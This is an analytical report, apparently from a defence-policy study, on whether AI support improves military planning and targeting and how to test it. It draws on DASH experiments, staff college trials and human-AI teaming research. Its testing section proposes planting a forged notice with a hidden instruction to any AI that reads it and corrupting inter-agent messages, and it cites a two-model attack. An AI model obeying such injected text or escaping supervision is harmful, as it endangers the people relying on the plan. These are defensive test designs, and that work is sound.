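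A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Several teams can work at once, and staffs may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. If each review took 30 minutes, 21 teams working round the clock could complete 1,000 in a day. Outsiders can't calculate the review time without knowing how many teams there were and when they did the work. Former officials and congressional witnesses have offered informed opinions rather than measurements. The former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

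The gravest allegation of poor checking concerns a school in Minab, hit on the first day. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The role of AI is less certain. Bloomberg, as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and reported that outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) noted in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

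If Bloomberg's account is right, more time for review would not have been enough alone. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been adequately updated. A reviewer who spent an hour comparing the target with that record would have wrongly confirmed the target.

Planners usually have more time than targeting teams and can correct an order before anyone carries it out. But a wrong figure in a plan can spread to every unit that relies on it, so the lesson about outdated records also applies to planners.

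### Safeguards and what they cost

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence units, and recommends combining training, design and procedure. The table covers five common proposals. The times are rough estimates for the evacuation plan and its eight parts.

| Safeguard | Main target | Experimental support | Time |
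|---|---|---|---|
| People write their own view first | Anchoring | Not tested separately in the aircraft experiments | One hour for one officer |
| The machine argues against the plan | Anchoring and fluent error | Indirect and mixed | 30 minutes to answer ten objections |
| A named officer validates each part | Fluent error and automation bias | Indirect, but the strongest of the five | 20 minutes for each part |
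| The staff logs disagreements | Automation bias and under-reliance | None found | Two minutes for each entry |
| The staff practises without the tool | Loss of skill | None found for commanders | Half a day a month, before the operation |

**Writing a view first.** Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before showing it to the software. The two aircraft experiments can't show whether this helps, because everyone in them answered before seeing any advice. Delaying access alone may not be enough, because the July team also started without AI. An officer who sketches an independent plan should therefore put numbers in it before seeing the software's version. The officer can write the plan while the software runs.

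A staff can have a model list objections to a plan in minutes, and some will be useful. But the weak ones will also read fluently, and if the same model wrote the plan, its objections may share the plan's blind spots. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment on interface design in which showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more appropriately, while written explanations changed little. The paper also warns that adding questions can lead to overthinking or under-reliance. A staff might do better to ask a second model for the three strongest objections than to work through ten.

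A staff can guard against over-reliance by naming an officer to check each part of the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Section chiefs in the 101st Airborne brigade caught wrong unit names and travel times this way. Each officer has to check against the source, for example by opening the host government's letter. One officer would need two hours and 40 minutes to check all eight parts, while eight officers working at the same time could finish in 20 minutes.

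Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose records that note possible bias in command decisions. A log of disagreements between officers and software can show whether the officers trust the software too much or too little, if they write down their own answer before seeing the software's. Suppose the two disagree ten times during the evacuation. The officers overrule the software six times and are wrong in four of those cases, then accept its answer four times and are wrong once. They may be trusting the software too little, though ten cases are too few to be sure. The log also leaves out cases in which officers and software agreed on a wrong answer, so somebody should check a few of the agreements as well.

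**Practising without the tool.** Wilcox and Metcalf advise users to stop and work unaided whenever AI begins to weaken their understanding of the plan. They also want planners to see models fail during staff training, before relying on them in an operation. For the evacuation, the staff could rebuild one day's convoy timetable on paper every month and record how long it takes. This would prepare them for a network failure even if AI turns out not to weaken their intuition.

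With eight officers free, a staff can complete the first three safeguards in just under two hours, even if it does them one after another. A staff with only 20 minutes should probably check the load-bearing assumptions against their sources, starting with permission to fly and the number of aircraft.

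## Evidence on whether AI support improves planning under pressure

Checking an AI's work takes time, so a headquarters needs to know whether planning with AI is still better than planning without it after people have done the checking. Public experiments provide only part of the answer, and three different comparisons are often confused in reports about them.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a headquarters sets 20 problems based on the evacuation, such as rescheduling convoys after a berth closes. Officers alone solve 12, the software alone solves 16, and officers using the software solve 14.

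| Comparison | Result | What the headquarters learns |
|---|---|---|
| Software against people | 16 to 12 | The software is better at these problems |
| Team against people | 14 to 12 | Officers do better with the software than without it |
| Team against the better of the two alone | 14 to 16 | Officers would have done better to accept every answer the software gave |

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" only when the pair also does better than the AI alone. The officers in this example achieve augmentation but not synergy.

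How well planning software performs alone does not predict how well officers will perform with it. The software can easily beat officers and still slow them down, for instance if they spend an hour working out where its answer came from. The hardest test is whether officers using the software outperform both officers alone and the software alone, but this isn't always the relevant test. If the commander has to understand and answer for a plan, the software can't be left to work alone, so the relevant comparison is between a staff with the software and a staff without it.

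### The Air Force experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has published more figures than any other service, from a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each round lasted two weeks and took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Programmers built tools there, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, tried them in simulations.

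In DASH 1, held in April 2025, four companies and one Air Force team built software to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian battle managers first ran a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software, and that their average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

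Only the decision time clearly measures the team's performance, because the other figures describe the software's output. If "on par" means the same error rate, the software produced three times as many invalid solutions as well as three times as many valid ones. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes one mixed staff doing both scenarios, with the tools only in the second, so they had already had some practice by then. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain.

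In the DASH 2 experiment in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as unaided teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70% of another company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

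Nobody can read 300 options during a fight. Because the tools ranked the options, it would be more useful to know how many of the top three were valid, but the published results don't include this. Variety may also matter more than quantity, because one different kind of option can be more useful than a hundred variations on the same airstrike. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* gives a battle manager's example: a reconnaissance aircraft would normally come to mind first, but a space sensor might do the job without endangering a crew. Another participant said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

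In a widely quoted result from DASH 2, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the software's plans were not completely viable. Major General Robert Claude described the results at a conference in September 2025, after DASH 3 had started, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) identifies the experiment as DASH 2. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a subtle error, a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. Claude blamed the two-week development time, which was too short for proper checks.

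Those remarks fit the official claim of accuracy "on par" better than they first appear to, since unaided crews make mistakes too. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is 120 times faster. Measured per option, as Breaking Defense did, it is 400 times faster:

(16 minutes ÷ 3) ÷ (8 seconds ÷ 10) = 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400

The Air Force's own figure for DASH 2 is sixteen-fold. These figures presumably measure different things, so none means much without a description of what was timed.

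At DASH 3, in September 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to generate complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and routes. American, Canadian and British operators faced problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The Air Force reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) that software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people produced.

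### What the 97% leaves out

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and a top score is partly luck. If seven tools would each get 80% of options right in the long run, and evaluators judged 20 options from each, the top score would average about 91%. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of options, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed.

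People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. According to Ohlund, the winning company also prepared the data for its software by standardising all of it, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The figure of under a minute presumably excludes that work. If the preparation took two hours, the software, which saved 18 minutes on each problem, would need seven problems to save time overall. That would suit a headquarters that uses the same data all week, but the software would be less useful if a freighter blocked the channel and staff suddenly needed data on a harbour they had never planned to use.

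Ohlund deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants often forgot or misremembered the briefing, but the best software did not. A real headquarters would ask a naval officer about the drifting ship, so 48% is a poor estimate of what specialists would achieve. People and software made errors at similar rates in DASH 1 and DASH 2. The much wider gap in DASH 3 may be due as much to harder problems as to better tools. But staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war, and this result suggests that software could help them most with those.

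The most awkward omission is weather, which Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* was a key focus of DASH 3. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced events such as a closed airfield by hand. Crews therefore had to deal with weather that the tools had little or no data on. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 was one that used a weapon unsuited to cloud, and DASH 3 gives little evidence that developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

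Finally, creating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would be right about two times in three:

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

Later steps might catch earlier errors, which would raise that figure. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

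The headline result also provides very little evidence about teams. Operators did work with the tools, and one called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the published figures compare options from software with options from people, and don't include a score for plans that people and software finished together. So although DASH 3 has "human-machine teaming" in its name, it supports a claim about how software compares with people.

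### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of decision in a single exercise called MASH. Six companies and a military team took part again, and each simulation combined tools from different developers. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time. During that week the team had practised, and the developers had changed the tools in response to users.

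The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the exercise also reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week, but the official account includes no numbers. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

In another DASH round in July, a crew led by a Space Force officer used tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The design looks better than in 2025, because software measured runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened. The Air Force may now have the data to compare human-machine teams with people working without the tools. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space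 Force integration*, reports the researchers' view that a well-designed team can free some of an operator's attention, but gives no performance figures. The 2025 figures remain the most detailed the Air Force has released, and they describe software that programmers wrote in two weeks more than a year ago.

### Two staff colleges

A staff planning an evacuation works over hours or days, rather than the minutes available in battle management. Two American staff colleges have tried using AI for this slower kind of planning.

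At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal AI support, and two others did it with AI agents they built on a Palantir platform. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Weist and Kepley, an instructor and a student at the college, reports that the larger group took about five hours and the pair about two. The parts listed for the larger group add up to five and a half hours, including half an hour of rehearsal. The pair spent an hour setting up the agents and an hour producing the documents.

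The saving in labour is proportionally larger than the saving in time. Fourteen people working for five hours use 70 person-hours, and two people working for two hours use four. Even if the pair's work had needed another ten person-hours of correction, it would have used a fifth of the larger team's labour.

The evidence on quality is much weaker. Weist and Kepley report that the AI brief scored 60% for "equivalence" to the human one, with 100% meaning an exact match. The score was 90% without the slides that depended heavily on graphics, because the agents could describe maps but not draw them. The AI brief also lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the instructions.

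Equivalence to the students' work is a poor measure of a plan's quality. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but on a strict reading of the scale, a statement would score lower for differing from the students' even if it was better, and higher for repeating their mistake. They don't say who did the rating or whether the raters knew which brief was which. The experiment also changed both the size of the group and the use of AI. Testing two students without AI would have shown how much the software contributed, and rating the agents' unedited output would have shown how much the two students added. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, so current models would probably do better, particularly with graphics.

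The brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that wrote three orders in about 23 hours each had no comparison group at all.

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College studied whether officers would use AI if they had the choice. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report on four exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, in which a small number of students had access to a language model. The college surveyed the students, and the vendor tracked their use. Students used the model most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers later on, but they may have been the students who were best at using it or liked it most.

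Students turned to the model most readily when they were working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked within their specialities and often found the model's answers redundant. Many also preferred to ask the person next to them. Chapa and Cantu recommend set points at which the team must compare its work with the model's.

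None of this measures the quality of the plans, which the college did not set out to do. But it does show that a headquarters may struggle to repeat an experiment's result, because a tool that helps when everyone has to use it may do little when people can ignore it. The artillery officer's habit is sensible but slightly worrying. Officers working outside their speciality have the most to gain from a model's general knowledge, but they are the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

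### Scale AI's 36%

The US Indo-Pacific Command prepared to use Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning tool for the Pentagon, in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, where the headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes one of the command's directors as saying it had already run one exercise with the tools.

Scale AI promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%" in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book. The page also mentions "real-world results" from Thunderforge at the Indo-Pacific and European commands, but doesn't make clear whether the 36% comes from Thunderforge. Nor does it state which tasks the company timed, how many staffs took part, what they used before or whether the plans were good.

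The heading and the text also describe different savings. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours if planning time fell by 36%, but about 7.4 hours if planners worked 36% faster.

The claim comes from a company that sells the product, and nobody can check it without a method. The size of the gain is still believable, perhaps more so than a sixteen-fold gain across a whole headquarters would be. Much of planning is meetings, approvals and waiting for information. If a staff spends 16 minutes of a four-hour process writing options, software that writes them instantly saves less than 7% of the total time.

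### When teams gain and when they lose

Research outside the armed forces has tested human-AI teams much more thoroughly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

On average, teams scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 41% of the better performer's solo scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.39, so a shortfall is likely but could be very small.

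Most of those studies predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends the evidence to October 2026, using AI agents to find, screen and analyse studies with minimal human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI teams performed worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The newer analysis suggests that better models have not removed the shortfall. It does not establish that teams have got worse since 2024, because the two intervals overlap and the methods differ. The agents may also have misread some studies.

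Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. A simple calculation helps to explain this. Let *a* be the share of the software's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that people spoil. The team's share of right answers is:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

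The team beats the software only when people correct more answers than they spoil:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*

Suppose people correct half of the software's errors. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, like one company's in DASH 2, they can wrongly change up to 21% of its correct answers and still improve overall accuracy. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, they can wrongly change only about 1.5%, or one in 65. A tired officer could easily make that many mistakes, for example by changing a travel time that was already correct.

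Planning tolerates more error than this formula implies, because a commander needs only one good course of action. Rejecting two good options out of ten may do no harm, but changing a correct fuel figure in the chosen plan might. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI teams gained more when creating something than when making a decision. A staff might therefore do well to use AI to draft options, and to be more careful about how it combines human and AI judgement when choosing between them.

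A team can outperform both of its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a convoy timetable contains ten errors. Working alone, the software would find seven and the staff would find five. If their chances of finding each error are independent, together they will find 8.5 on average. If the staff's five are all among the software's seven, together they will find only seven, the same as the software alone. In the evacuation, the software might be good at spotting ships and convoys that don't match, while an officer who has driven the road knows that the last hill takes twenty minutes.

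*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) concludes that real synergy remains rare in experiments, but it does occur. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the language model GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, answered 39% correctly alone, less than the average person, but people still did much better with it than without it. The gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them.

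The researchers link these gains to people who question the AI actively, check for errors and rely on it only as far as its reliability justifies. That would explain how a weak model can help, since even a wrong answer can prompt someone to see the problem differently. It also suggests that a headquarters should spend money on training as well as on a better model, although a link between skill and results doesn't prove that training will produce the skill. Both models date from 2024, and people may find it harder to improve on the output of today's models.

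### How strong the evidence is

| Claimed benefit | Strength of the evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strong for single tasks, weak for whole plans | Every DASH round with published figures found a large gain, but none timed planning from mission to order |
| Number of options | Strong | Software produced far more in DASH 2, though many may have been near-duplicates |
| Plan quality | Mixed | Software did about as well as people in two DASH rounds and much better in the third. The staff colleges did not measure quality properly |
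| Detection of failed assumptions | Almost none | No public experiment compared staffs with and without AI on this |
| Outcomes in real operations | Very weak | The evidence is mostly statements by officials, without a comparison |

The value of speed depends on what the force is waiting for. The evacuation moves 600 people a day, so if everything stopped while the staff wrote options, saving 16 minutes would allow about seven more people to leave. If flights and convoys were already running, the saving might make no difference. In an air battle, 16 minutes can decide whether an aircraft survives. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the kind of work in which speed matters most, and it should not be applied to slower planning without a new test.

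A test of how a staff handles failed assumptions needs to give it a plan, make one of the plan's assumptions false and record who notices. The experiments came close to this but did not do it. In DASH 3, people told the crews which airfields were closed, so nobody had to discover the closures. In the July 2026 round, the rules of engagement changed during the simulation, but the official account does not report how quickly anyone adjusted. Weist and Kepley write that AI revealed hidden assumptions in their mission analysis, but they give no example. MA-Bench covers only the earlier step of writing assumptions down.

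Officials make much larger claims about the war with Iran. Stanley told Congress that AI had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". That may be true of one step, such as searching imagery, but choosing a target is different from planning a campaign, and a shorter timeline doesn't necessarily lead to a better result. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports a claim about outcomes by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley is in a good position to know how crews used the tool. But counting the aircraft it saved requires estimating how many would have been lost without it, and crews may also have changed their routes or tactics for other reasons.

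The closest case to the evacuation comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts worked beside the command's operators during the war and built prototypes of dozens of apps. Building so many in wartime suggests that operators found at least some of them useful. The command could test whether the apps improved planning by comparing how often similar shipments planned with and without them arrived on time.

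## Testing a planning system before a headquarters relies on it

A headquarters can run its own trial to test whether staffs with a plan monitor notice failed assumptions sooner than staffs without one. It can also learn a good deal before anyone writes the software.

### Starting with a person in place of the software

Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project used "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a person plays the part of the AI. *Assessing novel C2 socio-technical AI enabled planning concepts*, by Attfield, Leggatt and colleagues, describes two of them. In one, planners spent two hours working out what gave an opponent its strength. Researchers played "Hey Socrates", a proposed tool that would spot omissions and departures from good planning practice. They followed the conversation and typed questions into the chat, using a set of guidelines.

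The other test, of the tool for predicting how governments and other groups would react, needed more preparation because the researchers had to build screens in advance. The screens' fixed content made the system rigid and potentially frustrating. Attfield and colleagues conclude that the method suits tools people talk to better than tools that work through maps and documents, which headquarters use constantly.

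A headquarters could try out a plan monitor in an afternoon by having an officer in another room do the software's job. The officer gets the reports on the port, compares them with the assumption table and sends warnings by chat. The staff soon finds out whether the warnings reach the right desk and whether anyone understands them. The officer can also deliberately miss half the failed assumptions in one session and a tenth in another. That would show roughly how accurate the software has to be before it helps, though not whether any software is that accurate.

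Turner and colleagues call such work formative because its purpose is to find out why a design succeeds or fails, not to give it a pass mark. A bad early result needn't end a project. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020 and that the test "did not go especially well". By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting.

### Setting up the trial

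Once they have working software, the organisers should define the decision they want to improve. "Better planning" is too vague to test. For the evacuation, the decision could be whether and how to change the plan when an assumption fails.

They then need four groups to compare:

- staffs working as they do now
- the software alone
- staffs with the software
- staffs with a better paper process, such as an assumption table with an owner and expiry date for every row.

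Organisers can easily forget to include the paper group, which writes the table without using the software, but writing the table may produce most of the benefit. Suppose staffs working as usual catch five failures in ten, staffs with the table alone catch seven, and staffs with both the table and the software catch eight. Without the paper group, the organisers would credit the software with all three extra catches, when it added only one.

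Organisers should assign teams at random and give them the same reports, planning time and amount of training. They should also run the test on the headquarters' own files. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that individual units keep much of the data such tools need in slides and their own spreadsheets, so a tool that works only on tidied data isn't ready for use.

The Air Force's July 2026 DASH round used a government-owned "orchestrator". According to Henley, competing companies' tools plug into it, so testers can swap one tool for another and keep everything else the same. Vendors also immediately received performance figures for each run. These figures help vendors improve a tool, but in a formal trial they should leave the tool unchanged until the trial ends.

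Each team works through six separate one-day episodes of the evacuation. In five of them, the organisers introduce one failure, such as a berth closing at 1000, and keep its timing secret. The other has no failure, so teams can't assume one is coming. All six include harmless changes, such as damage to a berth that no ship needs. If a team misses a failure, its old plan stays in force and counts as its answer.

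Graders should score the plans without knowing who made them. AI-written prose is often easy to recognise, so somebody has to put every plan into the same format first. Turner and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor standard for this level of planning, since plans are only better or worse, and people can tell which only in hindsight. Graders can still check whether a plan has enough ships, meets the host government's conditions and gets people out in time. Two graders should mark each plan independently, because experienced planners often disagreed when marking the MA-Bench briefs.

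A language model could do a first sort. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) would use language models as graders for exploration and triage, but not for certification. They cite research in which model graders changed their verdicts when somebody reworded the marking scheme. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

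### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | Planted failures the team reports ÷ failures planted | Four of five is 80% |
| Warning time gained | Time left to act when the team notices, minus the comparison group's | If ships must change course by 1900, noticing at 1300 instead of 1700 gains four hours |
| False alarms per day | Warnings with no real failure behind them ÷ days | Twelve in six days is two a day |
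| Time to a revised order | From the arrival of the first report of the failure to the new order | A report at 1000 and an order at 1430 is four and a half hours |
| Viability of the revised plan | Plans that graders judge workable ÷ plans due | Three of five is 60% |
| Wrong advice rejected | Planted wrong recommendations that people reject ÷ those planted | Seven of ten is 70% |

A team that misses a failure should score zero for time left to act. If the organisers leave missed failures out of the average, a team that catches only the obvious failures will look fast. They should also report failures caught and false alarms together, because a monitor can catch every failure by warning about everything.

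The last measure requires the organisers to plant wrong advice. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit, so a high rate alone is ambiguous. The organisers should also count how often people reject correct advice.

### How many teams the trial needs

Suppose staffs with the paper table produce viable plans half the time, and the headquarters would buy the software if it raised that to 70%. The organisers want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real improvement of this size four times in five. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent plans per group is:

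*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% level and 80% power, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates.

Plans from the same team are not independent, because a strong team tends to write several good ones. With five plans per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number has to rise by a factor of:

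1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Each group therefore needs about 168 plans, or 34 teams, so comparing two groups takes 68 teams and comparing all three takes 102. At this correlation, a team's plans never provide more information than five independent plans would, however many it writes, so each group needs at least 19 teams. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 140 teams per group.

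Published exercises are much smaller. At the Army's staff college, one team of 14 students and one pair did the mission analysis, and the UK project's evaluations used two planners. Henley lists seven development teams at DASH 3 but doesn't give the number of crews. An exercise with seven staff teams in each of two groups could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 90% or more. Detecting a rise as large as the one the Air Force reported, from 48% to 97%, would take only about five teams per group, so small exercises are adequate for finding very large effects. Kahn and colleagues could compare hundreds of people because each worked alone on a task that took seconds.

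A headquarters can reduce the number of teams it needs by having every team work both with and without the software, on different episodes. If strong teams outperform weaker ones by the same margin in both conditions, about 15 teams would be enough, each producing five plans with the software and five without. Half the teams should start with the software and half without it, to balance the effect of practice. But teams that start with the software may learn from its warnings what to look for and remember this when they work without it, which would make the software look less useful than it is.

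### Adding stress

The main comparison shows whether the software helps under normal conditions. Stress tests are designed to find ways it breaks, and they need far fewer teams because one clear failure may be enough to require a change.

**Lost connections.** The organisers cut the network for six hours without warning, then let the delayed reports arrive all at once. The monitor should show the port's status as unknown during the gap and should not treat the delayed reports as current. The staff should be able to keep working from paper.

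In a test of conflicting reports, the harbour master says a berth is open while the embarkation officer says it is shut. The organisers check whether the monitor shows the conflict or uses one report without flagging the disagreement.

The organisers of the test should plant false information, including a forged closure notice with a hidden instruction to any AI that reads it. Richard and colleagues warn that checking the format of such a text won't show whether it is safe. The organisers can also plant a false report on Day 2 and see whether the system still relies on it on Day 6. Once the staff finds the forgery, the organisers should time how long it takes for every timetable that used it to change.

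If the system consists of several AI agents, testers can corrupt a message between them. They might change "600 a day" to "60 a day" in a note from the agent that tracks shipping to the one that plans convoys. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can gain authority each time an agent passes it on.

Testing tired staff is harder to arrange, but a trial can run some episodes in the last hours of a night shift, as long as both groups are equally tired. The organisers could also vary how long people have to catch wrong advice, say 60 minutes or five, because in research on remote supervision, the time available strongly affected how well people took over.

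A model update in mid-trial is quite likely. If a headquarters can host four teams a week, 68 teams take 17 weeks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline and made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide assurance and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating because operators will bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. That's plausible, although people under pressure may also trust such a model too much.

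The organisers should freeze the model for the main comparison, then change it deliberately and rerun a fixed set of cases. If the new model would fail on 5% of such cases, it would pass 60 of them in a row only about one time in twenty:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sixty passes without a failure are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 5% on similar cases. Some teams should also repeat their episodes when the model changes, since they may have learned the old model's faults but not the new one's.

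These five stresses, each present or absent, make 32 combinations. Six well-chosen runs can cover all four combinations of any two stresses. This shortcut assumes that failures come from one or two stresses at a time. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this for AI agents.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and looked for the assumptions behind each. They found eight, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

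| What testers assume | How an agent could break it in the evacuation |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a few examples of each | Moving a repair crew and moving the port guards an hour before boarding are both "reassign a unit", but only one is dangerous |
| They know what information it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections are fixed | The staff links it to an airfield database after the test |
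| Repeated runs are comparable | An early difference changes every later step, so two staffs get different plans from the same reports |
| Results hold until somebody changes the software | It remembers its own earlier guesses and treats them as observations |
| Its goal stays the same | It starts to favour speed over safety, and nobody can tell whether new reports or a misread order caused this |
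| Parts that work separately work together | Agents for ships, convoys and guards each produce a sound plan, but with different boarding times |
| A person can step in | It changes the schedule faster than an officer can read it |

The researchers also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, found through personal contacts. They use the interviews mainly to inform and qualify their reading of the documents, so it is hard to tell how much the interviewees agreed. One interviewee described efforts to log every step an agent takes, including which tools it chooses and in what order, and to check the log against fixed rules and risk indicators. When those checks control a live system, developers have to trade off speed, accuracy and cost.

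The researchers identified the eight gaps mostly by reasoning, since they did not test a military system, and secret programmes may have closed some of them. The seventh gap has some experimental support. In a study they cite, two AI models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's requests, but the attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining the models.

A trial with whole staffs tests the people, software and data together, but its results can still become outdated. Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims about what a system does. "This system reads reports on the port and road during a sea evacuation and updates four indicators" is much easier to test than "This system supports planning", which is almost impossible to establish. A fixed rule can reinforce the narrower claim, for instance by blocking any message to a ship until a named officer approves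 the message.

The paper lists ten such claims, covering the first seven assumptions. It leaves the eighth, human supervision, to later research because testing it requires experiments on people. The trial would provide some of that evidence by measuring how much wrong advice participants reject.

Testing also has to continue once the system is in service. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed, feed it a sample of the live reports and compare its answers with those of the working system. If the answers start to differ, the working system's memory may have changed its behaviour even though nobody updated the software.

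### Qualifying people and recertifying units

The trial's results apply only to people with similar training. CSET recommends thorough training in a system's limits as well as its uses, and formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations. It also recommends regular certification for units, which would share their performance figures with data scientists and analysts. A responsible AI officer in each unit would record both system faults and user mistakes, as the services already do with accidents.

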